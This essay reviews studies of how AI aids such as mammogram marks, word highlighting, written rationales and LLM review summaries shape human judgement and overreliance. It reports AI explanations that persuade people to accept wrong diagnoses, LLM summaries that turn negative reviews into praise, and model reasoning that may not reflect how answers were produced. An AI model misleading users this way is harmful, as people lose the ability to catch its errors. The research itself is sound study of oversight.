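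Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, followed this up with 480 people, who all first took a short course on spotting fake reviews. Those who then saw words highlighted in a single colour did no better than those who had only the course. When the same highlights were green for words associated with genuine reviews and red for those associated with fake ones, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's prediction to the coloured words brought no significant further gain.

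The colours had already revealed the model's prediction. In one fake review, seven of the ten highlighted words were red and three were green. The model adds up word weights, so a reader who counts the colours is roughly repeating its calculation. This is a very clear example of an implied recommendation, and it worked about as well as an explicit one.

The highlighting also worked without readers understanding much about why words were marked. "Chicago" was marked red because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Readers could not easily guess this. In a preliminary study with 16 graduate students, all 12 who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why particular words mattered, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember.

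### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software analyses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and marks areas that look suspicious. The radiologist examines these areas and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998, and many clinics bought it before anyone had studied its effects on a large scale.

The first large study, by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, covered 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during that time. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), using the software led to 32% more recalls and 20% more biopsies, with no clear benefit for early detection. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, fell from 90.2%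 to 87.2%. Radiologists found slightly more cancers, but MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* notes that the increase was not statistically significant and was largely carcinoma in situ, which has not invaded surrounding tissue and may never become dangerous.

These results make more sense given that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks from the software for every mark it placed on a real cancer.

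*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) examined newer technology, comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists did no better with the software, detecting 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Neither this study nor the earlier one assigned the software at random, so differences between clinics or patients could have affected both results. However, England and Jiang (2015), in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, point out that radiologists who worked both ways detected a smaller share of cancers when they used the software, a difference that variation between radiologists cannot explain.

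However, two studies suggest that software that marks mammograms can help radiologists find cancer. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a randomized trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists re-read 120 old mammograms that had originally been judged normal, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have cancer. The radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers with marks and 32.2% without, but they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

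The signal detection measures that Benk and Miller applied to AI recommendations can also be applied to these pooled figures. The ability to tell cancers from other cases, d′, was about 0.50 without marks and 0.51 with them. The threshold for recall, c, fell from about 0.71 to 0.45. The marks therefore made radiologists more willing to recall women but hardly any better at choosing whom to recall. That may still be worthwhile in screening, where missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, but a clinic could get a similar effect by telling radiologists to recall women more readily.

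### Cancers that the software missed

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what happens when the software fails, which the averages do not show. The study assembled 60 cases in which the software performed unusually badly. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked only 10 in the right place. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 others and nothing on the remaining nine. Twenty professional readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 different readers saw them without it.

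| Share of cases that readers recalled | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 6% | 12% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films. Six experienced readers reviewed all the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and their answers led Alberdi and colleagues to treat six cancers as undetectable. With those six excluded, readers with the software still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers, 33% compared with 54% for readers without it.

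The two groups of readers were not formed at random, and the group with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant. But if it reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks would account for only 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and the misplaced marks for only 4 of the 13 points on wrongly marked ones. Lower skill is not an obvious explanation, since the group with the software included 12 consultant radiologists and the other group only six.

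The effect in ordinary clinics is probably smaller. All the readers with the software had used it in an earlier British trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Many did not notice, and five of the ten who returned a questionnaire said the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, but they use people without medical training. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe earlier work in which volunteers missed more cancers when the software's marks were absent or misplaced than when they had no software. In their own experiments, a mild warning that the marks could mislead had no effect, but a stronger one, with instructions on how to treat the marks, reduced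 both missed cancers and false alarms. When only 10% of the images contained a mass, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. This is discouraging for screening, where cancer is far rarer than 10%.

### The absence of a mark as evidence

It would be a mistake to put all of this down to laziness, because the absence of a mark is real evidence. Suppose that software puts at least one mark on 95% of mammograms with cancer and on 70% of those without. These numbers are fictional, but Alberdi and colleagues' software was similarly free with its marks, averaging about two per case. The weight of evidence for cancer is then

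- ln(0.95 / 0.70) = +0.31 if there is a mark, and
- ln(0.05 / 0.30) = −1.79 if there is none.

If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a mark raises the probability to about 8 in 1,000, and the absence of marks lowers it to about 1 in 1,000. When software marks nearly everything, the absence of marks is more informative than a mark, even though the designers intended the marks to provide the information. Alberdi and colleagues make the same point and note that relying on the absence of marks may be rational.

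In the earlier trial, readers saw every case twice, once with the software and once without, and changed their decision about 28% of the time. When they had been unsure about a normal case without the software, they tended to move towards the correct decision with it, so the software may have reassured them. The same reassurance would be harmful if the software had missed a cancer.

The 5% is an average over all cancers, though. Without the software, Alberdi and colleagues' readers recalled 90% of the cancers it marked correctly, but only 46% of those it left unmarked. The software missed the cancers that people also find difficult. The absence of a mark is therefore much weaker evidence against cancer than the average suggests when a shadow is faint and ambiguous, which is when a radiologist would most like a second opinion.

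People may also misjudge the average. For a given rate of missed cancers, finding no marks is more reassuring if the software rarely gives false alarms. If the software in the example above marked 10% of normal mammograms instead of 70%, the weight of finding no mark would be −2.89. The radiologists in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* took the false alarm rate into account when the software reported cancer but not when it reported none.

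A loan officer can draw the same kind of inference when the AI highlights nothing in a file. The officer cannot tell how reassuring that should be without knowing what the system looks for and how often it misses it.

### Similar past cases

A system can show similar past cases and their outcomes instead of marking the current case. For example, a doctor looking at a mole would see photographs of similar moles with their confirmed diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues tested this in 2020. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, the forms of help in their study were a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and images of similar lesions. They found that the probabilities for each diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than the similar images did.

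The similar images may still suggest an answer. If 12 of the 16 nearest matches are melanomas, the doctor can infer a probability of about 75%. But the doctor can also check whether the matches closely resemble this mole, which takes more work than reading a bare probability but isn't possible with the number alone. It would be useful to compare the two when the system is wrong, since that is when checking should help.

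Lai and Tan's version hid the answer more thoroughly. It showed participants the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one, so they could not count outcomes and had to judge the resemblance themselves. The pairs alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Sessions with the pairs averaged 14.4 minutes, the longest of any condition, compared with 8.3 minutes for people who saw the prediction and its stated accuracy.

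### Highlighted sources in language model answers

Highlighting is now also used to show where a language model's answer comes from. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models tag the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them, with matching colours to link the two. In principle, someone checking the answer could then trace each step back to its source in the question.

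They tested this on 63 students, who had up to two minutes to decide whether each of 10 answers to arithmetic or reading questions was correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers with the highlights removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84% | 79% |
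| Wrong answers that students rejected | 55% | 72% |

The students worked faster and accepted more of the answers, both correct and incorrect. In signal detection terms, c fell by about 0.34 and d′ dropped slightly, from 1.39 to 1.14. Since everyone saw the model's answer, this is the effect of adding an explanation to a recommendation. Random shading had a similar effect in the hotel experiment. Nguyen and colleagues did not record where people looked, so we can't tell whether they skipped the text without highlights, though the 15 seconds they saved is consistent with that.

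Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. On their figures, the gain on right answers and the loss on wrong ones balance when the model is right about 75% of the time. If a model is right 90% of the time, people would judge about 815 of 1,000 answers correctly with highlights and 782 without, but they would also accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. Highlights would therefore improve average accuracy but make the checking worse for anyone whose purpose is to catch errors.

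Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that good highlights save time and effort in classification tasks, while poor ones reduce accuracy. Readers cannot tell good highlights from poor ones without reading the rest of the text. Other signals can also discourage checking. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a language model asked people clarifying questions about their request and then produced a text with planted errors. People reported 23% of the errors in parts related to a question, compared with 37% in other parts. They may have assumed that the parts the model had asked about were correct.

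### Do marks only save search time?

Several of the results above suggest that highlighting does more than save people the trouble of searching. Those results would look different if everyone, given more time, would reach the same decision without the marks.

Saved searching doesn't seem to explain the effects of highlighting in Lai and colleagues' experiment. The clearest evidence is that one-colour and two-colour highlights marked the same ten words, and so saved the same amount of searching, but only the two-colour version improved accuracy. Random shading saved no useful searching, but it made people agree with the model more often. Hotel reviews are also short enough to read in full, so there is little searching to save.

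The results for language model answers support the same conclusion. Students with a two-minute limit caught fewer errors with highlights than without them, even though they had time to spare, so the highlights did more than make checking quicker.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched each mammogram before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start. When the marks were correct, the people who searched first missed slightly more cancers (11% compared with 6%). This suggests that the marks affected what people found, not only how fast they searched.

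The size of the marks seems to matter too. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers were more likely to recall normal cases when the marks were larger. A small mark already shows a reader where to look, so a larger one should add nothing. But this is weaker evidence, because the software may have put larger marks on areas that looked more suspicious.

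Results for cancers the software did not mark are harder to interpret. If marks only saved time, readers who saw none would search the whole image as usual and find as many cancers as readers without the software. Alberdi and colleagues' readers found fewer. The software may still have affected only their search, if they stopped too early and would have judged the cancer correctly had they looked at it. Alberdi and colleagues think this happened in some cases, but they also have reason to believe that readers sometimes noticed an abnormality and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

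Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether readers looked at the cancers they failed to recall. The answer would affect what clinics should do, because making readers finish their search before they see any marks should help those who stop too early, but would do much less for those who find the cancer, see that the software has not marked it, and change their minds.

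## Reasons added to a recommendation: skin lesions and business proposals

Most AI tools that give reasons also give an answer. The reasons might help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or they might just make every answer more convincing. In the hotel review experiment, random shading made people follow the prediction more often, although it gave them no reason to. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers measure the added effect of the reasons, Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) in the loan example, separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

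### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). (A different team tested AI summaries of search results.) Each person judged 12 photographs, half of them melanomas, both with and without help from an AI system. The AI was right about 10 of the 12, close to its usual accuracy.

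Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis. One randomly chosen group saw it with only a confidence level. The other groups got a heatmap of the areas that influenced the diagnosis, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by the language model GPT-4V.

| Change in accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
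| Diagnosis and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Diagnosis and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Diagnosis and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the effects of written reasons as a 13.4% improvement and a 21.1% drop. These are percentage points, as a quick calculation confirms. The AI was right about 10 images in 12, so the overall change with written reasons should be

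10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 = 7.7,

which is the figure in the last column.

Across the four kinds of help in the first two columns, the more one helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, written reasons improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

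The extra harm from written reasons is less certain than it appears in the table. After adjusting for age, gender and other differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

Even poor reasons persuaded participants. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, written reasons had an especially clear advantage over heatmaps among low-rated explanations, at 11.7 points. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

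The misleading paragraphs rarely contained made-up details. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the paragraph said that the two halves of the mole did not match. A lay person can see in the photograph that this is roughly true, but doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal in a harmless mole. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious paragraphs might have misled people less.

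Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. Across all four kinds of help, AI raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 6.1 points overall. Since half of the images were melanomas, accuracy on those must have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly reduced how often people mistook harmless moles for cancer. That would spare them worry and unnecessary appointments, but the AI did little to reduce missed melanomas, which can be fatal.

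### Doctors with the same help

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the same kinds of help with a much harder task. The doctors saw photographs of 34 skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, without seeing the patient or any medical history. The AI was right in about 79% of cases on average.

Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. Showing them the AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and showing it with written reasons raised it by 17.7 points. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, and the confidence interval for the effect of adding reasons ran from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The experiment therefore found no evidence that adding reasons made doctors more accurate, but it cannot rule out that doing so made them considerably less accurate than the diagnosis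 alone did.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that doctors differ from lay people because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Only 11.5% of the doctors' unaided diagnoses were right, so their accuracy could not fall much. The few doctors who had the correct diagnosis seem mostly to have kept it, which is some evidence of resistance. But most started with a wrong diagnosis, and switching to the AI's equally wrong one would not have changed the score.

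The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. Most doctors had two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each of these cases would have a 0.885² = 78% chance of getting them all wrong if there were two, and a 0.885³ = 69% chance if there were three. The measure would therefore count most doctors who ignored the AI as deferential.

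The same problem affects two of the study's other findings. Deferential people did worse before they saw any AI advice, but people who do worse are also more likely to get the few relevant cases wrong on their own. The 320 medical students who did the doctors' task were also more deferential than the doctors, which could partly reflect weaker diagnostic skills.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall, as do Xu and colleagues, who also note that earlier research outside dermatology found that AI misled medical experts too. It would therefore be risky to assume that doctors in general can withstand bad reasons.

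Written reasons seemed to help doctors judge how far to trust themselves. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. This could be valuable because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. But the 153 doctors were divided among four kinds of help, so only about 38 would have seen written reasons, and the result needs repeating.

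Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the share of deferential doctors was 19 points higher when written reasons came first. This was the largest increase for any kind of help, although each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 doctors. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the meal experiments, answering first did not make people learn from the reasons, so committing first may protect a doctor's initial opinion without making the doctor think harder about the AI's.

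### Screening business proposals

Unlike diagnoses, many decisions can't be marked right or wrong. MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose, received 48 proposals for a 2024 challenge on health equity, and each had to pass an initial screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) turned this screening into a field experiment with 228 people, of whom 72 were experts with ties to MIT Solve and 156 were community screeners.

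The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria for failure. In one condition screeners worked alone, in another they saw the recommendation, and in a third they also saw a written rationale. The rationale is a plausible case for the recommendation, produced by the same process as the recommendation, and Lane and colleagues point out that it does not show how the model works.

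Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. When the AI failed a proposal on objective criteria, which concern facts that people can verify, screeners followed it about equally often whether or not it gave a rationale. When it failed a proposal on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale.

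The experts were no more resistant than the other screeners. This seems to conflict with the results for doctors, but expertise may help only when the expert has something to check a claim against. A doctor can compare a claim about a rash with rashes they have seen over the years, but an expert who reads that a proposal is not very original has no similar standard.

The later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. It concludes that the rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that quality was measured against the judgement of four experts, so an "error" here is a disagreement with that panel. Nobody yet knows which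 ventures would have succeeded.

Okoone also reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, and 54% of the time when they had not seen its advice. The 54% is a baseline for how much agreement would have happened anyway. The overall rates for the two AI conditions were nearly identical even though the rationale had an effect, because that effect was concentrated in certain rejections.

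Those rejections were often wrong by the panel's standard. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version of the paper as finding that rationales "substantially" increased false negatives, meaning screeners rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Okoone adds that screeners also passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. Neither gives error rates, so the size of this tradeoff is unclear.

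In the 2025 version of the paper, screeners made better decisions with an AI recommendation than alone, whether or not it came with a rationale. In the version that Wright quotes, only the recommendation without a rationale improved their decisions. Adding a rationale to the recommendation did not improve decision quality in either version.

Screeners have only two options, so when a rationale persuades one to follow advice they would otherwise have rejected, the decision becomes right if the AI is right and wrong if the AI is wrong. If extra compliance leaves overall quality unchanged, the AI must have been wrong in about half of the cases where the rationale changed the decision. People judging moles also complied more, but their accuracy rose on average because the extra compliance was mostly with correct advice.

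A mistaken rejection is also hard to discover, because a strong proposal that fails the first screening is not reviewed again, while a weak one that passes will face more reviewers. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that systems could give reasons for both accepting and rejecting a proposal. This is the same idea as showing evidence for every price band in the house price experiment.

In the earlier version of the paper, mouse tracking showed that when the AI failed a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were also shown a rationale. It is unclear from the clicks whether these screeners spotted a mistake by examining the advice closely, or disagreed from the start and looked for material to justify their view.

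### Law school questions and visual puzzles

Reasons can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each of 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. All four groups saw its answers. One group also saw reasons from the AI, another saw reasons from a human expert, and a third saw the probability that the AI gave to each option.

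| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's reasons improved both of the first two columns. Explanations that only make people more compliant would raise the first and lower the second. People given the AI's reasons were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. The group given only the AI's answer scored below 60%, so they would have done better by copying it every time.

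The study was small, however. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered four questions where the AI was wrong, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% means 38 correct answers out of 80 instead of 22. The improvement in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is weaker, because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. Even in the best group, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

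Cohen and colleagues got quite different results with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a visual pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap.

Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the AI's answer, but their confidence did not increase (3.66 alone and 3.61 with the answer, on a five-point scale). Adding the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

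In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read a paragraph of reasons recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors on the puzzles, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. This difference just missed statistical significance. The two groups also had help from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

Cohen and colleagues became more cautious about what these results mean. They first called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and blamed fluent explanations for increasing reliance on AI, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In the August 2026 revision, they dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no kind of support works best everywhere. The later conclusion fits the data better, since the AI's fluent paragraphs gave the best results on the LSAT questions.

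### The cost of checking

The leading explanation for these differences comes from Vasconcelos et al., who ran the maze experiments. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier than doing the task unaided. SmarterArticles reports that in Vasconcelos et al.'s five studies, with 731 people, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

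Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI helped people with a reading comprehension task. They could check the AI's answer by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Vasconcelos considers both equally hard, so she was not surprised that people simply accepted the answer.

A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose a loan officer believes that the AI is right with probability p, and that checking would correct a wrong recommendation with probability s. If avoiding a wrong decision is worth V to the officer and checking costs C, it is worth checking when

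(1 − p) × s × V > C.

For example, an officer might think that the AI is right 80% of the time, that a check would catch half of its errors, and that avoiding a bad decision is worth 20 minutes of work. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 minutes. The officer will skip the check if it means rereading the whole file for 15 minutes, but will do it if the AI's reasons point to the page of the bank statement with the missed payment, so that checking takes one minute.

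But the same reasons can make the AI seem more reliable. If they convince the officer that the AI is right 95% of the time, a check is worth only 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes, and the officer will skip even the one-minute check. Because reasons can make checking quicker but also make it seem unnecessary, whether they lead to more checking depends on the task and on how persuasive they are.

This fits most of the results above. The reasons for an LSAT answer are about a short passage on the same page, so the reader can check them in seconds. SmarterArticles points out that a description of a visual pattern in words is harder to use, because the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. In the screening experiment, rationales increased compliance on subjective criteria, where screeners had no facts to check them against, and made no clear difference on objective ones.

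The mole experiment shows that a reason must be easy to evaluate as well as easy to look up. Anyone can see whether the two halves of a mole match, but it is harder to know what a mismatch implies. The paragraph gave lay people no help with that beyond saying that the mismatch pointed to melanoma. On this account, expertise matters because it makes the same sentence much easier to check. The US medical device rule relies on a similar idea when it treats doctors' ability to review the basis for a recommendation themselves as a safeguard.

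Ease of checking doesn't readily explain why expert-written reasons helped people much less than the AI's reasons did on the LSAT questions. Both kinds were about the same sort of passage, so they should have been about equally easy to check. But people rated the AI's reasons as clearer (4.40 compared with 3.70 on a five-point scale), so poor writing may have made the expert's harder to check. Cohen and colleagues also changed the AI model and the style of explanation between the puzzles and the LSAT questions, so ease of checking may not be the only reason results differed between those tasks.

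A better test would keep the questions and the AI the same and vary only how easily people can check the reasons. The screening experiment comes close, because the same people used the same AI for both types of criterion. But which criteria counted as objective depended on MIT Solve's rubric, so the two types may also differ in other ways.

### Professionals and average effects

Two experiments with professionals working in their own field had more encouraging results. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that adding explanations to AI advice cut the median error rate in a manufacturing task to a fifth of the rate with unexplained advice. A worker with the product at hand may be able to check a reason just by looking, so the account that explanations help when they are easy to check would predict a benefit here.

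*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found a smaller gain among dermatologists. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which weights accuracy on each type of lesion equally, by 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists fixated on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests they were working harder on those cases, as people checking the advice should.

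Primary care physicians in the experiment by Xu and colleagues had no such gain. They have less training in skin disease than dermatologists, and they had to choose from hundreds of possible diagnoses. Both differences would make the AI's reasons harder to check, although the studies also used different AI systems and explanations.

Reviews give conflicting impressions of how often explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies of the effect on clinicians' decisions and classifies 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found no significant improvement.

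These results can both be true. The imaging review covers clinicians working on images, who are better placed than most people to check an explanation. It also counts only the direction of each result, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, while a meta-analysis combines effect sizes. The larger analysis mixes tasks where checking is easy with tasks where it is nearly impossible. Gains in one group could cancel out losses in the other, so an average near zero is a poor guide to any particular tool.

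Only six of the imaging studies measured effects on safety. Two found positive effects, two found negative effects, one found mixed effects and one found none. Safety depends heavily on what happens when the AI is wrong, which a study can easily miss if its AI rarely makes mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) explains that if the AI is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer are almost always right, and every kind of explanation seems to work well. Experimenters therefore need to include enough wrong answers to show whether people are evaluating the AI's output or just accepting it.

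### Reasons that may not be the AI's own

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) recommend discouraging people from asking language models to justify their outputs to users. They argue that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and that its resemblance to human reasoning makes the model seem like a mind worth deferring to. They cite research in which an apparent explanation increased trust even when its content was random.

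The first of these arguments matters a great deal if people use the reasons to judge the system, but less if they use them to judge the answer. If asymmetry played no part in an AI's diagnosis, a paragraph about asymmetry won't help a hospital find out whether the AI relies on irrelevant features of a photograph. But someone who reads that an LSAT argument confuses correlation with causation can check this against the passage, however the model arrived at that sentence.

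A general ban on reasons would therefore remove the most effective kind of help in the LSAT experiment along with the most harmful kind in the mole experiment. Lack and colleagues' advice makes more sense for lay people with medical questions, who can't easily check the answer or the reasons. The evidence is against that advice for tasks where people can check a claim against a text in front of them, but this evidence comes from one small study.

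People may not check even when checking is easy. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to its source. In Kornowicz's income experiment, many people did not always open both sides of the evidence, although they could earn a bonus for accuracy. In terms of the inequality, these people may have thought the AI reliable enough, or the stakes low enough, that checking wasn't worth even a few seconds.

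## AI summaries of product reviews

Amazon, Walmart, Best Buy and many other shops now put an AI summary above their customers' reviews. The summary covers what reviewers liked and disliked without recommending a purchase. Shoppers can check it against the reviews underneath, but it is meant to save them from having to read those reviews.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI summaries of product reviews change what people say they would buy. They had 70 people read either a customer's original review or a language model's summary of it, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review.

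The claim that people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary appears in the paper's abstract and in UC San Diego's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The difference is actually 32 percentage points (84% versus 52%), or 31.4 using the unrounded figures in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to say they would buy (84 / 52 = 1.62).

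### Summaries that turned criticism into praise

In replies to the paper's peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that each summary in this experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so neither number measures the effect of an ordinary AI summary. UC San Diego describes the items as "extreme framing changes". Some people read complaints or mixed opinions while others read praise for the same product, so it is unsurprising that their answers differed.

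The experiment shows that a badly wrong summary can change a stated decision when people have no original review to compare it with. Its effect on real purchases is less clear. More than half of the answers were "yes" even after a neutral or negative review, which suggests that people said yes rather easily when no money was involved. The price they were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%.

The statistical test also makes the result look slightly more certain than it is, because it treats every answer as independent. The reported test statistic implies roughly 690 answers, or about ten per person. But the gap is large enough that it would probably still be statistically significant if each person counted only once.

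### The framing-change rate

To find out how often summaries change the sentiment of their source, Alessa and colleagues had a classifier label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. If source i has the label cᵢ and its summary has the label sᵢ, the *framing-change rate* over n summaries is

φ = (1/n) × Σ 1[cᵢ ≠ sᵢ],

where 1[cᵢ ≠ sᵢ] is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Here is the calculation for five fictional reviews:

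| Product | Original review | AI summary | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | Positive | Neutral | Yes |
| Kettle | Negative | Negative | No |
| Radio | Neutral | Negative | Yes |
| Keyboard | Positive | Positive | No |
| Headlamp | Negative | Positive | Yes |

Three of the five labels differ, so φ = 3/5 = 60%. The rate doesn't measure the size or direction of the changes. If positive counts as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, the five changes are −1, 0, −1, 0 and +2, so average sentiment stays the same.

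A change of label is not always a mistake. In one real review, a customer praised a tablet's apps and price, complained about its storage and battery, and ended up returning it. The AI summary gave the praise less space, and the label changed from neutral to negative. Since the customer returned the tablet, a shopper might consider the summary fair.

The classifier, a language model called GPT-4o-mini, also makes errors. Its labels matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 test reviews. If it independently mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries, even perfectly faithful summaries would appear to change sentiment about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92² = 0.154). The true figure should be lower, since a review that is hard to classify probably has a summary that is hard to classify too. Still, three of the six models that Alessa and colleagues tested had rates of about 15% on product reviews,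 so classification errors could account for a good part of those rates.

| Framing-change rate | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
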